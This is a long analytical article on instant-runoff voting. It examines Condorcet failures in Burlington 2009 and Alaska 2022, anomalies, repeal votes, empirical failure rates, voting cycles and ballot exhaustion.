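Some of Begich's supporters had no vote in the final round between Palin and Peltola. Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022* reports that 11,243 of his ballots were exhausted and another 47 gave the same ranking to more than one candidate. Together these ballots outnumber Peltola's winning margin of 5,240 votes, but Palin would have needed almost three-quarters of them to win. If they had split between Palin and Peltola in the same proportions as Begich's other ballots, Palin would have gained only about 3,100 votes on Peltola.

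### Were these centre squeezes?

Montroll had 28.9 percent of the ballots that still counted when he was eliminated, and Begich had 28.5 percent. Both were below the one-third that would have guaranteed victory. Montroll trailed Kiss by 428 votes, and Begich trailed Palin by 5,163.

Montroll and Begich were strong in second preferences. In Burlington, among voters who ranked a second choice from the last three candidates, 85 percent of Kiss's supporters and 75 percent of Wright's picked Montroll. In Alaska, among voters who ranked a second choice, 90 percent of Palin's supporters and 91 percent of Peltola's picked Begich.

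On a perfect left-right line, nobody ranks the middle candidate last, and the ballots in both elections come fairly close to this. Among voters whose ballots gave a full order of the three, 13 percent put Montroll last in Burlington, compared with 35 percent for Kiss and 52 percent for Wright. In Alaska, only 6 percent put Begich last, compared with more than 45 percent each for Peltola and Palin. Both elections therefore look much like the centre squeeze in the simple model.

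The parties in Burlington fit that pattern, with the Democrat politically between a Progressive and a Republican. In Alaska, the candidates' personalities also seem to have mattered. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Alaska usually elects Republicans to the House, but that Palin was unusually polarising. A majority apparently wanted a Republican, and a majority also wanted somebody other than Palin, so Begich was the only candidate who satisfied both.

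Clelland writes that when IRV eliminates a majority-preferred candidate, the finalists are often more polarising. That describes Palin better than Peltola, whom Graham-Squire and McCune call moderate in their 2023 survey, so IRV's failure in Alaska did not put an extremist in office. The result was still harmful by Condorcet's standard, because most voters with a preference between Begich and Peltola preferred Begich.

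### How staying home could have helped

Some of Palin's supporters would have got a better result by not voting. Voting theorists call this a *no-show anomaly*. The voters in question ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last, and there were 34,049 of them. Graham-Squire and McCune consider what would have happened if 5,400 had stayed home:

| | Actual election | With 5,400 fewer voters |
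|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 53,573 |
| Begich | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| First out | Begich | Palin |
| Final round | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 | Begich 82,459, Peltola 79,451 |

If 5,400 Alaskans who ranked Palin first, Begich second, and Peltola last had stayed home in 2022, Palin would have fallen behind Begich, and officials would have eliminated her. Of her remaining ballots, 28,649 would have gone to Begich and 3,652 to Peltola, and Begich would have won by 3,008 votes. By staying home, the 5,400 voters would have gotten their second choice instead of Peltola, who actually won.

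The anomaly occurs only if at least 5,164 but fewer than 8,408 of these voters stay home. With fewer than 5,164 absences, Palin stays ahead of Begich. The upper limit exists because these voters also ranked Begich above Peltola, so Begich loses a vote in the final round for each one who stays home, and he led Peltola by 8,408.

Burlington came close to having the same no-show anomaly, which in its strict form requires every absent voter to prefer the new winner. On Bristow-Johnson's figures, 741 of Wright's supporters would have had to stay home for Wright to fall behind Montroll. If all of them had preferred Montroll to Kiss, their absence would have erased Montroll's 588-vote lead over Kiss. Bristow-Johnson instead has 587 Wright supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss stay home, along with 154 who ranked only Wright, and Montroll then wins by one vote. However, the 154 expressed no preference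 between Montroll and Kiss, so their ballots do not show that they would have preferred this result. Graham-Squire and McCune list a strict no-show anomaly for Alaska but not for Burlington.

In both elections, the winner could also have lost by gaining support. This *monotonicity anomaly* comes from the same change in the order of elimination. If 6,000 Alaskans who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Peltola would have had 81,799 first preferences, but Palin would have dropped to 52,973 and been eliminated before Begich. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451.

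Kiss was in the same position. Graham-Squire and McCune move him to first place on 750 ballots that had ranked Wright first, 450 of which had ranked only Wright and 300 of which had ranked Kiss second. Wright falls to 2,547 votes, seven fewer than Montroll, and is eliminated. Montroll then beats Kiss 4,067 to 3,927.

With three candidates, both anomalies require that the candidate eliminated first would beat the winner head-to-head, and that a shift in votes too small to reverse that result would change who is eliminated. Both conditions can hold in a cycle as well as in a Condorcet failure. Voters could not necessarily have exploited these anomalies deliberately. In Alaska, thousands of Palin's supporters would have had to know before the election that she would lose to Peltola, that Begich would beat Peltola, and roughly how many of them should stay home.

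### Burlington repeals IRV, then brings it back

Republicans and Democrats unhappy with the 2009 result collected signatures to repeal IRV, and Burlington voted on the repeal in March 2010. It passed by 3,972 votes to 3,669, or 52 percent to 48. Repeal won a majority in only two of the city's seven wards, but those two, which had been Wright's strongholds, voted heavily against IRV.

It is hard to say how much of this was a response to Montroll's elimination. Kiss had become unpopular by then, partly because of a scandal over Burlington Telecom, the city's telecommunications company, and some observers saw the vote as a referendum on him. The people who gathered the signatures said they objected to IRV itself. The ward results fit either explanation, since Wright's supporters had reason to dislike both the mayor and the method that elected him.

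Repeal did not solve the problem exposed by the 2009 ballots. Burlington went back to electing the leading candidate if that candidate had more than 40 percent of the vote, and otherwise holding a runoff between the top two. Under that rule, Wright and Kiss would have gone to a runoff in 2009, and Montroll would still have been eliminated. If the same people had voted in the runoff with the same preferences, Kiss would have won again.

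Burlington brought back ranked ballots in stages. In 2020 the city council voted 6 to 5 to bring back IRV, but Mayor Miro Weinberger vetoed the measure. He accepted a version that covered only council elections, and voters approved it in March 2021 by 64 percent to 36. Two years later voters extended IRV to elections for mayor and several other offices, starting in March 2024.

Bristow-Johnson wanted Burlington to keep ranked ballots but count them differently. Under his preferred method, *bottom-two runoff*, officials compare the two candidates with the fewest votes head-to-head in each round and eliminate the loser. A majority-preferred candidate wins every such comparison, so is never eliminated. In 2009, Montroll and Kiss would have been the bottom two of the last three candidates, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss and then Wright. The same method would have elected Begich in Alaska,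 where he would have beaten Palin and then Peltola. Burlington chose the ordinary IRV count instead.

### Alaska keeps its system

After the special election, Palin called IRV "crazy", "convoluted" and "confusing", and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, called it a scam to rig elections. Judging by the ballots, Begich's supporters had more reason to complain than Palin's, because she would have lost to either opponent and her presence kept Begich, the other Republican, from winning.

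Peltola kept the seat in a rerun that November, when she was the majority-preferred candidate. Begich defeated her in 2024 by 164,861 votes to 156,985 in the final round. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, FairVote, 2026) reports that in 2026 Begich held the seat with 51.35 percent in the final round, while Peltola won a US Senate seat with just over half of first preferences.

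Alaskans adopted the system in 2020 and voted against repealing it in 2024 and 2026. Huang describes the 2026 result, about 54 percent to 46, as the widest margin of the three votes. Percival put the lead at 18,655 votes in the unofficial count of November 13. The Alaska Division of Elections lists the results as official as of November 23.

Both votes on repeal came after Begich's elimination in 2022, so that result did not turn a majority of voters against the system. But the votes are weak evidence of what Alaskans think of Condorcet failures. The 2026 measure would have abolished the open primary, IRV, and rules on disclosing the sources of political donations. A voter could have opposed it to keep any of the three, and the ballot had no option to keep the rankings but change how officials count them.

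## How often has each rule missed the majority-preferred candidate in recorded elections?

Researchers examining the published ballots of American single-seat elections have found two in which IRV missed the majority-preferred candidate: Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022. That is 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the elections studied, depending on which ones the researchers include. On the same ballots, plurality voting would have missed the majority-preferred candidate in both elections and probably in at least five more. IRV's miss rate is low mostly because that candidate was seldom at risk of losing.

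### The American count

Graham-Squire and McCune collected ballots from 182 American elections, held between 2004 and 2022, in which no candidate had a majority of first preferences. They left out elections with a first-preference majority because IRV always elects the candidate who has one. One of the 182 had no majority-preferred candidate. IRV elected the majority-preferred candidate in 179 of the other 181, a failure rate of 1.1 percent.

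Two later studies used larger collections of elections from FairVote's public repository of ranked ballots. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, analysed 421 elections from 2004 to 2023, of which 419 had a majority-preferred candidate. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, analysed 510 elections for public office between 2004 and 2024 and 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association. All but two of these 538 elections had a majority-preferred candidate.

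Fox and Bruyns tested rules that award points for each place on the ballot, and Todd and Volić proposed a new rule. Neither pair set out to measure IRV's failure rate, but both discuss Burlington and Alaska as IRV failures, and Todd and Volić identify no others.

| Collection | Elections with a majority-preferred candidate | IRV misses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 181 | 2 | 1.1% |
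| Fox and Bruyns | 419 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Fox and Bruyns, without majority winners | 191 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Todd and Volić | 536 | 2 | 0.4% |

The collections overlap heavily, so the rows are not independent evidence. Each collection contains the same two failures, and only the number of other elections differs. In Fox and Bruyns's collection, 228 of the 421 elections had a majority winner, and excluding those doubles the failure rate.

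Two failures are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If Graham-Squire and McCune's 181 elections were a random sample, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 percent. The larger collections contain no further American failures in the ballots gathered for 2023 and 2024, and they don't cover 2025 or 2026.

IRV's record compares well with those of some other ranked rules. Fox and Bruyns tested five versions of the *Borda count*, which gives candidates points based on their place on each ballot and elects whoever has the most. These missed the majority-preferred candidate in 2.6 to 5.5 percent of the 419 elections (roughly 11 to 23).

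### How often would plurality voting have missed?

Plurality voting misses the majority-preferred candidate whenever someone else leads on first preferences, so anyone with the rankings can count its failures. It missed in both Burlington and Alaska, so its total is at least as high as IRV's. Plurality's total also includes every election in which IRV elected a majority-preferred candidate who had trailed on first preferences.

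The 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, is a clear case. Shawn Bunney led on first preferences in a field of four. Once officials had eliminated the weakest candidate, the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune tabulate stood as follows:

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,661 | Bunney | Goings | McCarthy |
| 27,375 | Bunney | McCarthy | Goings |
| 63,654 | Bunney | None | None |
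| 13,602 | Goings | Bunney | McCarthy |
| 44,138 | Goings | McCarthy | Bunney |
| 19,687 | Goings | None | None |
| 12,330 | McCarthy | Bunney | Goings |
| 59,502 | McCarthy | Goings | Bunney |
| 20,376 | McCarthy | None | None |

Bunney had 118,690 votes, Pat McCarthy 92,208 and Goings 77,427. IRV eliminated Goings and elected McCarthy over Bunney by 136,346 to 132,292. McCarthy also beat Goings head-to-head, by 119,583 to 105,088, and Fox and Bruyns confirm that she was the majority-preferred candidate in the full field. Bunney, whom plurality voting would have elected, also lost to Goings head-to-head, by 136,929 to 131,020.

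The 2020 election for San Francisco's District 7 supervisor was similar. With three candidates left, Engardio led with 14,119 votes, followed by Melgar with 11,652 and Nguyen with 10,855. Melgar, the majority-preferred candidate, won under IRV, beating Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370 after Nguyen was eliminated.

Another part of Graham-Squire and McCune's survey implies three more cases. They searched for elections in which some voters could have changed the result by *compromising*, which means moving up to first place a candidate they liked better than the winner. In four elections, this was the only anomaly they found. One was in Pierce County, and the other three, which they describe as having similar dynamics, were Oakland's 2010 mayoral race, a 2016 council race in Berkeley and a 2017 council race in Minneapolis.

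In each of these elections the winner was majority-preferred, so compromising could not have beaten the winner in a final round. It could only have worked by leaving the winner last of three. The compromising voters had not ranked the winner first, so the winner's total would have stayed the same while both rivals finished above it. For both to finish above it, that total must have been less than a third of the votes. The leader of three candidates always has at least a third, so the winner had been running second.

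That makes seven elections in which the majority-preferred candidate was not leading when three candidates remained:

| Election | Majority-preferred candidate | Position among the last three | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | McCarthy | Second, 14,781 ahead of third | Elected |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Montroll | Third, 428 behind second | Missed |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | Quan | Second, under 2,400 ahead of third | Elected |
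| Berkeley council District 2, 2016 | Davila | Second, under 130 ahead of third | Elected |
| Minneapolis council Ward 3, 2017 | Fletcher | Second, under 370 ahead of third | Elected |
| San Francisco supervisor District 7, 2020 | Melgar | Second, 797 ahead of third | Elected |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Begich | Third, about 5,160 behind second | Missed |

A plurality count at that stage would have missed the majority-preferred candidate in all seven, or 3.9 percent of the 181 elections, compared with 1.1 percent for IRV. In Pierce County, Burlington and Alaska, someone other than the majority-preferred candidate is known to have led on original first preferences. In the other four, transfers from minor candidates could have changed who was leading, though this is unlikely to have happened often.

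Seven is a minimum because Graham-Squire and McCune were looking for anomalies, and most come-from-behind wins under IRV involve none. For example, if the majority-preferred candidate starts second with 38 percent of first-choice votes and overtakes a leader with 42 percent, plurality voting would have missed that candidate, but the election would not appear on a list of IRV's defects.

Plurality voting missed the majority-preferred candidate in at most about 24 percent of the more than 200 American ranked-ballot elections that McCune and McCune analyzed. They computed the winner of each election under seven methods, including plurality, IRV and a Condorcet method. According to Fox and Bruyns, the two methods that disagreed most were plurality and one version of the Borda count, which still chose the same winner about 76 percent of the time. Plurality and the Condorcet method must therefore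 have agreed at least that often. The maximum would be higher for the elections without a majority winner, since those contain all the disagreements.

The true figure could be close to either end of the range from 4 to 24 percent. McCune and McCune concluded that the choice of method matters less often than much of the theoretical literature suggests. *Counting Methods in Ranked Preference Elections* (2023) instead emphasizes that changing the method would have changed the winner in "a nontrivial number of elections". The two conclusions are compatible because a method can change the winner in one election out of ten and not in the other nine.

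The largest study supports the same conclusion as the seven cases, though its published summary gives few numbers. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, a research group that Volić directs, examined about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections in 2024 and 2025, around half of them political. It found that IRV and Condorcet methods agreed "an overwhelming amount of the time" and that choosing between them would make little practical difference. *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (McCormick, 2025) reports that plurality voting performed worst of the methods tested. That result is based on several standards, including resistance to spoilers and to strategic voting, so it is not a measure of Condorcet efficiency.

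### Most elections put nobody at risk

Judging from the ballots, IRV's failure rate of about 1 percent seems to be low in good part because difficult elections are rare, though IRV may also handle those elections well.

Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 American IRV elections had a majority winner. They excluded these elections from their sample, and adding 100 of them would lower the failure rate from 1.1 to 0.7 percent. The sample still includes many easy cases, such as elections in which one candidate has 48 percent of first preferences and no serious rival. That candidate is almost as safe as one with 51 percent.

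A more demanding test would include only elections in which the majority-preferred candidate had less than a third of the votes when three candidates remained, because a candidate with more than a third cannot be eliminated at that stage. All seven elections in the table meet this condition. McCarthy had 32.0 percent and Melgar 31.8, and the compromising argument implies that the winners in Oakland, Berkeley and Minneapolis were also below a third.

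IRV missed the majority-preferred candidate in two of the seven elections. The true rate for such elections may well be lower, because the seven include every known failure but perhaps not every success. A majority-preferred candidate who started with 32 percent and won without producing an anomaly would be missing from the list. The record therefore supports a failure rate of at most two in seven when the majority-preferred candidate has less than a third of the three-way vote, though the sample is very small. A plurality count of the three candidates misses every time in this group, because a candidate with less than a third of the vote cannot be leading.

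Several of IRV's successes were also narrow. Davila kept her place in the Berkeley count by fewer than 130 votes, and Fletcher kept his in Minneapolis by fewer than 370. If either had fallen to third, IRV would have eliminated another majority-preferred candidate. In Burlington, 429 more votes would have put Montroll ahead of Kiss and into the final round. Small changes in a handful of races could easily have made the American total of such failures zero, or four or five.

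IRV's failure rate also depends on where it is used. Of the 182 elections, 120 came from New York City, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland, all heavily Democratic cities, and New York's were party primaries. A centre squeeze needs strong candidates on both sides of a middle one, which is less likely when most serious candidates come from the same party. The two failures happened in Burlington, where a Republican faced more than one strong opponent, and in Alaska, where two Republicans faced a Democrat. Those two places accounted for only 15 of the 182 elections.

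Picking out those two places after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, and Alaska's other 12 elections in the sample had no failures. Still, a rate drawn mostly from big-city elections is weak evidence of how IRV would perform in close general elections for governor or senator.

### Australia and Scotland

Australian elections are a better test in one respect, because parties there have competed under IRV for generations. Todd and Volić examined 328 of them, including mayoral races in New South Wales in 2021 and elections to the state legislatures of New South Wales and Victoria between 2015 and 2023. Every one had a majority-preferred candidate.

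McCune and Wilson, using 325 Australian elections from the same body of data, identify the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, a municipality in Sydney, as a centre squeeze in which IRV did not elect the majority-preferred candidate. They found it while studying how often IRV elects the weakest of the last three candidates, and by one version of the Borda count the Hunters Hill winner was the weakest. They would have missed any IRV failure that elected a stronger candidate. One failure in about 325 elections, or 0.3 percent, is therefore a minimum for Australia.

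McCune and Wilson also found a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, in which an IRV count of the ballots does not select the majority-preferred candidate. That election does not belong with Burlington and Alaska because it filled more than one seat, but the American total depends partly on what counts as an IRV election.

The same difficulty affects nearly all the Scottish data. Scottish councils fill three or four seats by the single transferable vote, and researchers use the ballots to work out who would have won if there had been only one seat. But parties that hope for several seats nominate several candidates, and voters divide their first preferences among them. According to Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, only 13 of 1,128 Scottish elections had a majority winner, whereas more than half of Fox and Bruyns's American elections did.

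McCune and Wilson also used a version of the Scottish ballots that keeps only one candidate per party, to make them more like ballots from a single-seat race. IRV elected the candidate who was, by one measure, the weakest of the last three in 26 elections on the original ballots and 16 on the condensed ones. These are not Condorcet failures, but the difference shows how much the number of candidates per party can affect results.

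Scotland's ballots are more useful for counting cycles. Todd and Volić found no majority-preferred candidate in 14 of 1,070 Scottish elections (1.3 percent), compared with two of 538 in the United States and none in Australia. Even the Scottish cycles can be artificial. In Aberdeenshire's West Garioch ward in 2022, the three candidates in the cycle, Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith, all won seats, so voters never had to choose among them.

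### Rankings from outside politics

Cycles are much more common in small private polls. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote, and only 73.6 percent had a majority-preferred option. The polls that did have one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. With so few ballots, two options can easily tie, which can leave no majority-preferred option even without a cycle. The near-absence of cycles in public elections therefore applies to large electorates choosing among a few well-known candidates, and ranked ballots do not guarantee it.

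Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 sets of rankings, mostly from sport and music charts. In one data set, each "voter" is a stage of the Tour de France, with riders ranked by their times. In another, each is a day, with songs ranked by their popularity on Spotify. From every source they drew 500 artificial elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 votes. Most of these elections had a majority-preferred candidate, and different voting rules often chose the same winner, but some sources gave quite different results from the rest.

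Such rankings are a fair test of whether agreement between voting rules occurs only in politics, but they provide much less evidence about centre squeezes. Riders do not position themselves between rivals to attract votes, as politicians can, and 15 candidates drawn at random do not resemble the field in a mayoral race.

Rankings by actual people in other settings come closer. Graham-Squire and McCune describe earlier work that resampled ballots from the American Psychological Association into tens of thousands of simulated elections and found an extremely low rate of IRV failures. Another study, using a survey taken before the 2015 election in the Austrian state of Styria, also found little evidence of such failures. But if the psychologists were never split into two camps with a compromise candidate in between, resampling their ballots could not produce an electorate that was.

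### The two American cycles

The two American elections with no majority-preferred candidate are a 2021 council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis and a 2022 school board race in District 4 of Oakland. Both were extremely close.

Five candidates ran in Minneapolis. After two eliminations, the Democrat Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, the Democratic Socialist Robin Wonsley Worlobah had 2,879, and the Green incumbent Cam Gordon had 2,800. Officials eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes.

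In Oakland, three candidates competed. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, reconstructed the ballots, which come to the following once write-in candidates are removed:

| Ballots | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 3,563 | Hutchinson | Manigo |
| 2,337 | Hutchinson | Resnick |
| 2,327 | Hutchinson | None |
| 4,194 | Manigo | Hutchinson |
| 2,150 | Manigo | Resnick |
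| 1,846 | Manigo | None |
| 3,095 | Resnick | Hutchinson |
| 3,180 | Resnick | Manigo |
| 3,740 | Resnick | None |

Nick Resnick led with 10,015 votes. Mike Hutchinson had 8,227 and Pecolia Manigo 8,190. A correct IRV count eliminates Manigo and elects Hutchinson.

Each candidate in both elections beat one rival and lost to the other:

| Election | Comparison | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 |
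| Minneapolis | Arab beats Gordon | 4,324 to 4,099 | 225 |
| Minneapolis | Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 |
| Oakland | Hutchinson beats Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 | 256 |
| Oakland | Resnick beats Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 | 599 |
| Oakland | Manigo beats Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 | 48 |

The Oakland election is better known for a counting error. County officials had set the counting software so that it ignored 235 ballots whose first ranking was blank or named a write-in candidate, even though they ranked an official candidate lower down. Without those ballots, Hutchinson had 8,112 votes and Manigo had 8,153. The software therefore eliminated Hutchinson instead of Manigo, and Resnick beat Manigo in the final round. Resnick took office in December 2022. Officials announced the error later that month, Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023. McCune calls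 it the first documented American case in which a processing error in a ranked election produced the wrong winner.

The Minneapolis cycle is less certain because voters could rank only three of the five candidates. McCune points out that the cycle might have disappeared if they had been able to rank all five. He considers Oakland's the first documented American election without a majority-preferred candidate in which voters could rank every candidate.

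Condorcet efficiency excludes both elections, but the margins suggest that this does not hide a near-failure of IRV. In Minneapolis, if ten of Gordon's supporters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab, Arab would have beaten both rivals, and IRV would have elected her. In Oakland, if 25 of Resnick's supporters had moved Hutchinson above Manigo, Hutchinson, the actual IRV winner, would have become the majority-preferred candidate.

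Both cycles were much closer to being successes for IRV than failures. For IRV to have failed, the eliminated candidate would have had to be majority-preferred. In one election, that would have required 113 of Worlobah's supporters to switch their second choice from Arab to Gordon, and in the other, 300 of Hutchinson's supporters to switch theirs from Resnick to Manigo.

Plurality voting and IRV elect different candidates in only one of the two elections. In Minneapolis, Worlobah led narrowly on first preferences, so both rules elect her. In Oakland, plurality voting elects Resnick, who lost to Hutchinson by 256 votes.

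### Why ordinary plurality elections cannot be checked

All the plurality figures above come from elections that used ranked ballots, which are a small part of American voting. Volić, Schultz and McCune say that the United States has 520,000 elected officials and that plurality voting chooses nearly all of them. As Condorcet complained, plurality ballots record no second preferences, so they rarely show whether the winner was majority-preferred.

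A winner with more than half the vote was certainly the majority-preferred candidate. A smaller share alone is very little evidence either way, because candidates with almost identical shares can have very different leads. In Pierce County, Bunney had 41.2 percent among the last three candidates, compared with McCarthy's 32.0 percent. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York, Donovan Richards had 41.3 percent but led Crowley by only 192 votes out of 195,096.

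According to the rankings, Bunney would have lost to either of his two rivals, even though his position looks much stronger than Richards's on a plurality ballot. In the other race, Richards beat Crowley by 92,222 to 91,153 and Van Bramer by more than two to one. Richards was therefore the majority-preferred candidate, and both rules elect him.

So a plurality winner without a majority is only evidence that a failure was possible. Counting every such winner as a failure would overstate the number of failures, perhaps greatly, because many of these winners would have beaten each rival head-to-head. Assuming that the leader was usually the majority-preferred candidate would understate the number. Polls that ask for full rankings can help in individual races, but their margin of error is often larger than the margins that decide head-to-head comparisons. For example, Bunney lost to McCarthy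 by 1.5 percentage points.

Ranked ballots are an imperfect substitute for the missing evidence. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that people might have voted differently under another rule. A city that had kept plurality voting might also have had fewer candidates.

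## What does a majority mean when voters leave candidates unranked?

Many voters in ranked elections name only one candidate. McCune and Wilson take about 35 percent of ballots as typical for American elections. Because of these short ballots, a winner can have a majority by one measure and not by another. Three claims are easy to confuse:

1. The winner has a majority of all ballots cast.
2. The winner has a majority of the ballots still counting in the final round.
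3. Among voters who express a preference between two particular candidates, a majority prefers one of them.

### Three majorities in Alaska

Voters in Alaska's August 2022 special election cast 188,582 ballots for Peltola, Palin or Begich, so a majority of all ballots would have been 94,292. Nobody reached it in either of the comparisons that people argue about most:

| | Peltola against Palin (final round) | Begich against Peltola |
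|---|---|---|
| Votes | 91,266 to 86,026 | 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Ballots with no preference between the two | 11,290 | 21,272 |
| Winner's share of all ballots | 48.4% | 46.6% |
| Winner's share of ballots with a preference | 51.5% | 52.5% |

Graham-Squire and McCune, who read a few unusual ballots differently, give Peltola 91,277 votes, which is also 48.4 percent.

The final round is a head-to-head comparison, so anyone who says that Peltola won with a majority should also accept that a majority preferred Begich to her. If a majority has to be more than half of all ballots, neither statement is true. Begich still beats Palin by that stricter standard, with 53.7 percent, but no candidate beats both rivals. Alaska would then have had no majority-preferred candidate, so IRV could not have failed to elect one.

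Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The Failure of Instant Runoff Voting*, defines an *absolute majority* as more than half of all ballots and a *simple majority* as more than half of the ballots that express a preference. If 45 voters choose A, 40 choose B and 15 abstain, A has a simple majority of 53 percent, and nobody disputes A's election. Head-to-head comparisons normally use the simple majority, but the choice of standard can matter in law. According to *The Legality of Ranked-Choice Voting*, two state constitutions and some state statutes require the winner to have a "majority of votes". A result like Peltola's would satisfy such a clause only if exhausted ballots were excluded from the total.

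### How often does the winner have less than half of all ballots?

Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American elections and found that the IRV winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast in 95 of them (52.2 percent). They left out 100 or more elections with a majority winner. Including those would lower the rate to 34 percent or less, still far above the rate of Condorcet failures.

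Some places limit how many candidates a voter may rank. Minneapolis allows three and New York City allows five. Such a limit prevents a full ranking only if there are at least two more candidates than ranks, because a voter who ranks three of four candidates has also shown who comes last.

| | Limit prevented a full ranking | Full ranking possible |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 72 | 110 |
| Winner below half of all ballots | 57 (79%) | 38 (35%) |
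| Average winner's share in those elections | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Lowest winner's share | 24.3% | 42.2% |

The lowest share was in San Francisco's District 10 in 2010, where fewer than a quarter of the voters supported the new supervisor even after all transfers.

The difference between the two columns probably exaggerates the effect of the limits. A limit of three rankings matters only when at least five candidates run, and crowded races have more exhausted ballots even without a limit.

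### Rank limits, short rankings and mistakes

In *Ballot (and voter) "exhaustion" under Instant Runoff Voting*, Burnett and Kogan (2015) separated the causes of ballot exhaustion by examining images of more than 600,000 ballots from four elections. Each election let voters rank up to three candidates, and each winner finished with less than half of the valid ballots.

| Election | Winner's share of all ballots | Ballots exhausted | Exhausted ballots with three different candidates | Exhausted ballots with only one candidate marked |
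|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 45.6% | 10.2% | 0.2% | 79.8% |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 45.1% | 11.6% | 48.5% | 21.1% |
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 45.7% | 9.6% | 17.1% | 49.6% |
| San Francisco mayor, 2011 | 43.4% | 27.1% | 60.4% | 19.4% |

In San Francisco, voters could rank only three of the 16 candidates. Ed Lee won 60 percent of the final round but only 43.4 percent of all ballots. Most of the exhausted ballots came from people who had used all three rankings, and some of them might have ranked a finalist if they had been allowed more. Pierce County had only four candidates, so the limit made no difference there. Nearly all of its exhausted ballots came from voters who had left rankings blank or repeated a name.

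Between 5 and 12 percent of voters in the four elections listed the same candidate more than once. Burnett and Kogan suspect that some misunderstood the system, though others may have wanted to show strong support.

Abolishing rank limits would therefore reduce the number of exhausted ballots but not eliminate them. Otis (2022), in *Ballot usage analysis and design recommendations for RCV elections*, also found more exhausted ballots in contests where voters could not rank every candidate. But when Portland, Maine, let voters rank all 15 candidates for mayor in 2011, almost 18 percent of valid ballots were still exhausted before the final round.

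Rank limits seem to affect the winner's share much more often than they affect who wins. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) shows that, in theory, different limits can produce as many as *k* − 1 different winners from the same preferences among *k* candidates. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, tested the effect of limits on 1,171 elections in which voters could rank every candidate. They deleted all rankings below a chosen rank and recounted the ballots. Keeping only the top three ranks left the winner unchanged in 96.8 percent of the elections with five or more candidates.

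Most of those were Scottish elections for several seats. Among the 132 single-seat elections, limiting voters to two or more rankings changed the winner in only three. One was a 2021 Republican primary for New York's city council, in which Kepi wins if only two rankings count and Carr wins if three or more do. The test assumes that voters would not change their top choices because of a limit. But a Minneapolis voter whose three favourites have no chance of winning might well use one of the three available rankings for a stronger candidate.

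### Requiring voters to rank everyone

Voters for Australia's House of Representatives must number every candidate. No valid ballot can run out of ranked candidates, so the IRV winner always has more than half of the valid ballots, and all three kinds of majority are the same in the final round. In some Australian state elections, such as those in New South Wales, voters may stop after their first preference.

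Requiring voters to rank every candidate has two drawbacks. As *Electoral Systems Used around the World* (2016) points out, IRV guarantees a majority only of ballots that are neither spoiled nor exhausted. If officials reject incomplete rankings, some ballots that would have been exhausted are spoiled instead, and even their first preferences are not counted. Voters must also rank candidates they know nothing about or consider equally bad, so part of the winner's majority may not reflect any real preference.

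Nor does a full ranking prevent a centre squeeze: in the 100-voter election, every voter ranked all three candidates, and IRV still eliminated C.

### Does IRV guarantee a majority winner?

Advocates often say that instant-runoff voting produces majority winners. FairVote's Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson (2026) write in *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms* that ranked-choice voting "ensures majority rule" and that under it "winners need majority support". They list two senators, 17 House members and a governor who won in November 2026 with less than half of the vote. The governor, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had 45.49 percent.

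Pat McCarthy won Pierce County under IRV with almost the same share of all ballots, 45.6 percent, so she too lacked a majority by the measure Buskey and colleagues apply to plurality winners. But most voters with a preference between McCarthy and Bunney favored McCarthy, whereas a plurality count does not reveal whether Blackburn would have beaten her Democratic opponent one-on-one. IRV guarantees the winner a majority over the last remaining opponent only among voters who express a preference between the two, which is less than advocates promise in their slogan.

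FairVote has also made a weaker claim, quoted by Burnett and Kogan, that the IRV winner is "at least acceptable to a true majority". If a first or second preference counts as acceptance, Peltola barely meets this standard, with 50.3 percent of Alaska's ballots ranking her first or second, compared with 71.7 percent for Begich. McCune and Naber (2026) note in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* that she would have reached a slight majority of all ballots if officials had gone on to eliminate Palin and transfer her votes. They don't consider this a satisfying way to win a majority, since no opponent would be left by then.

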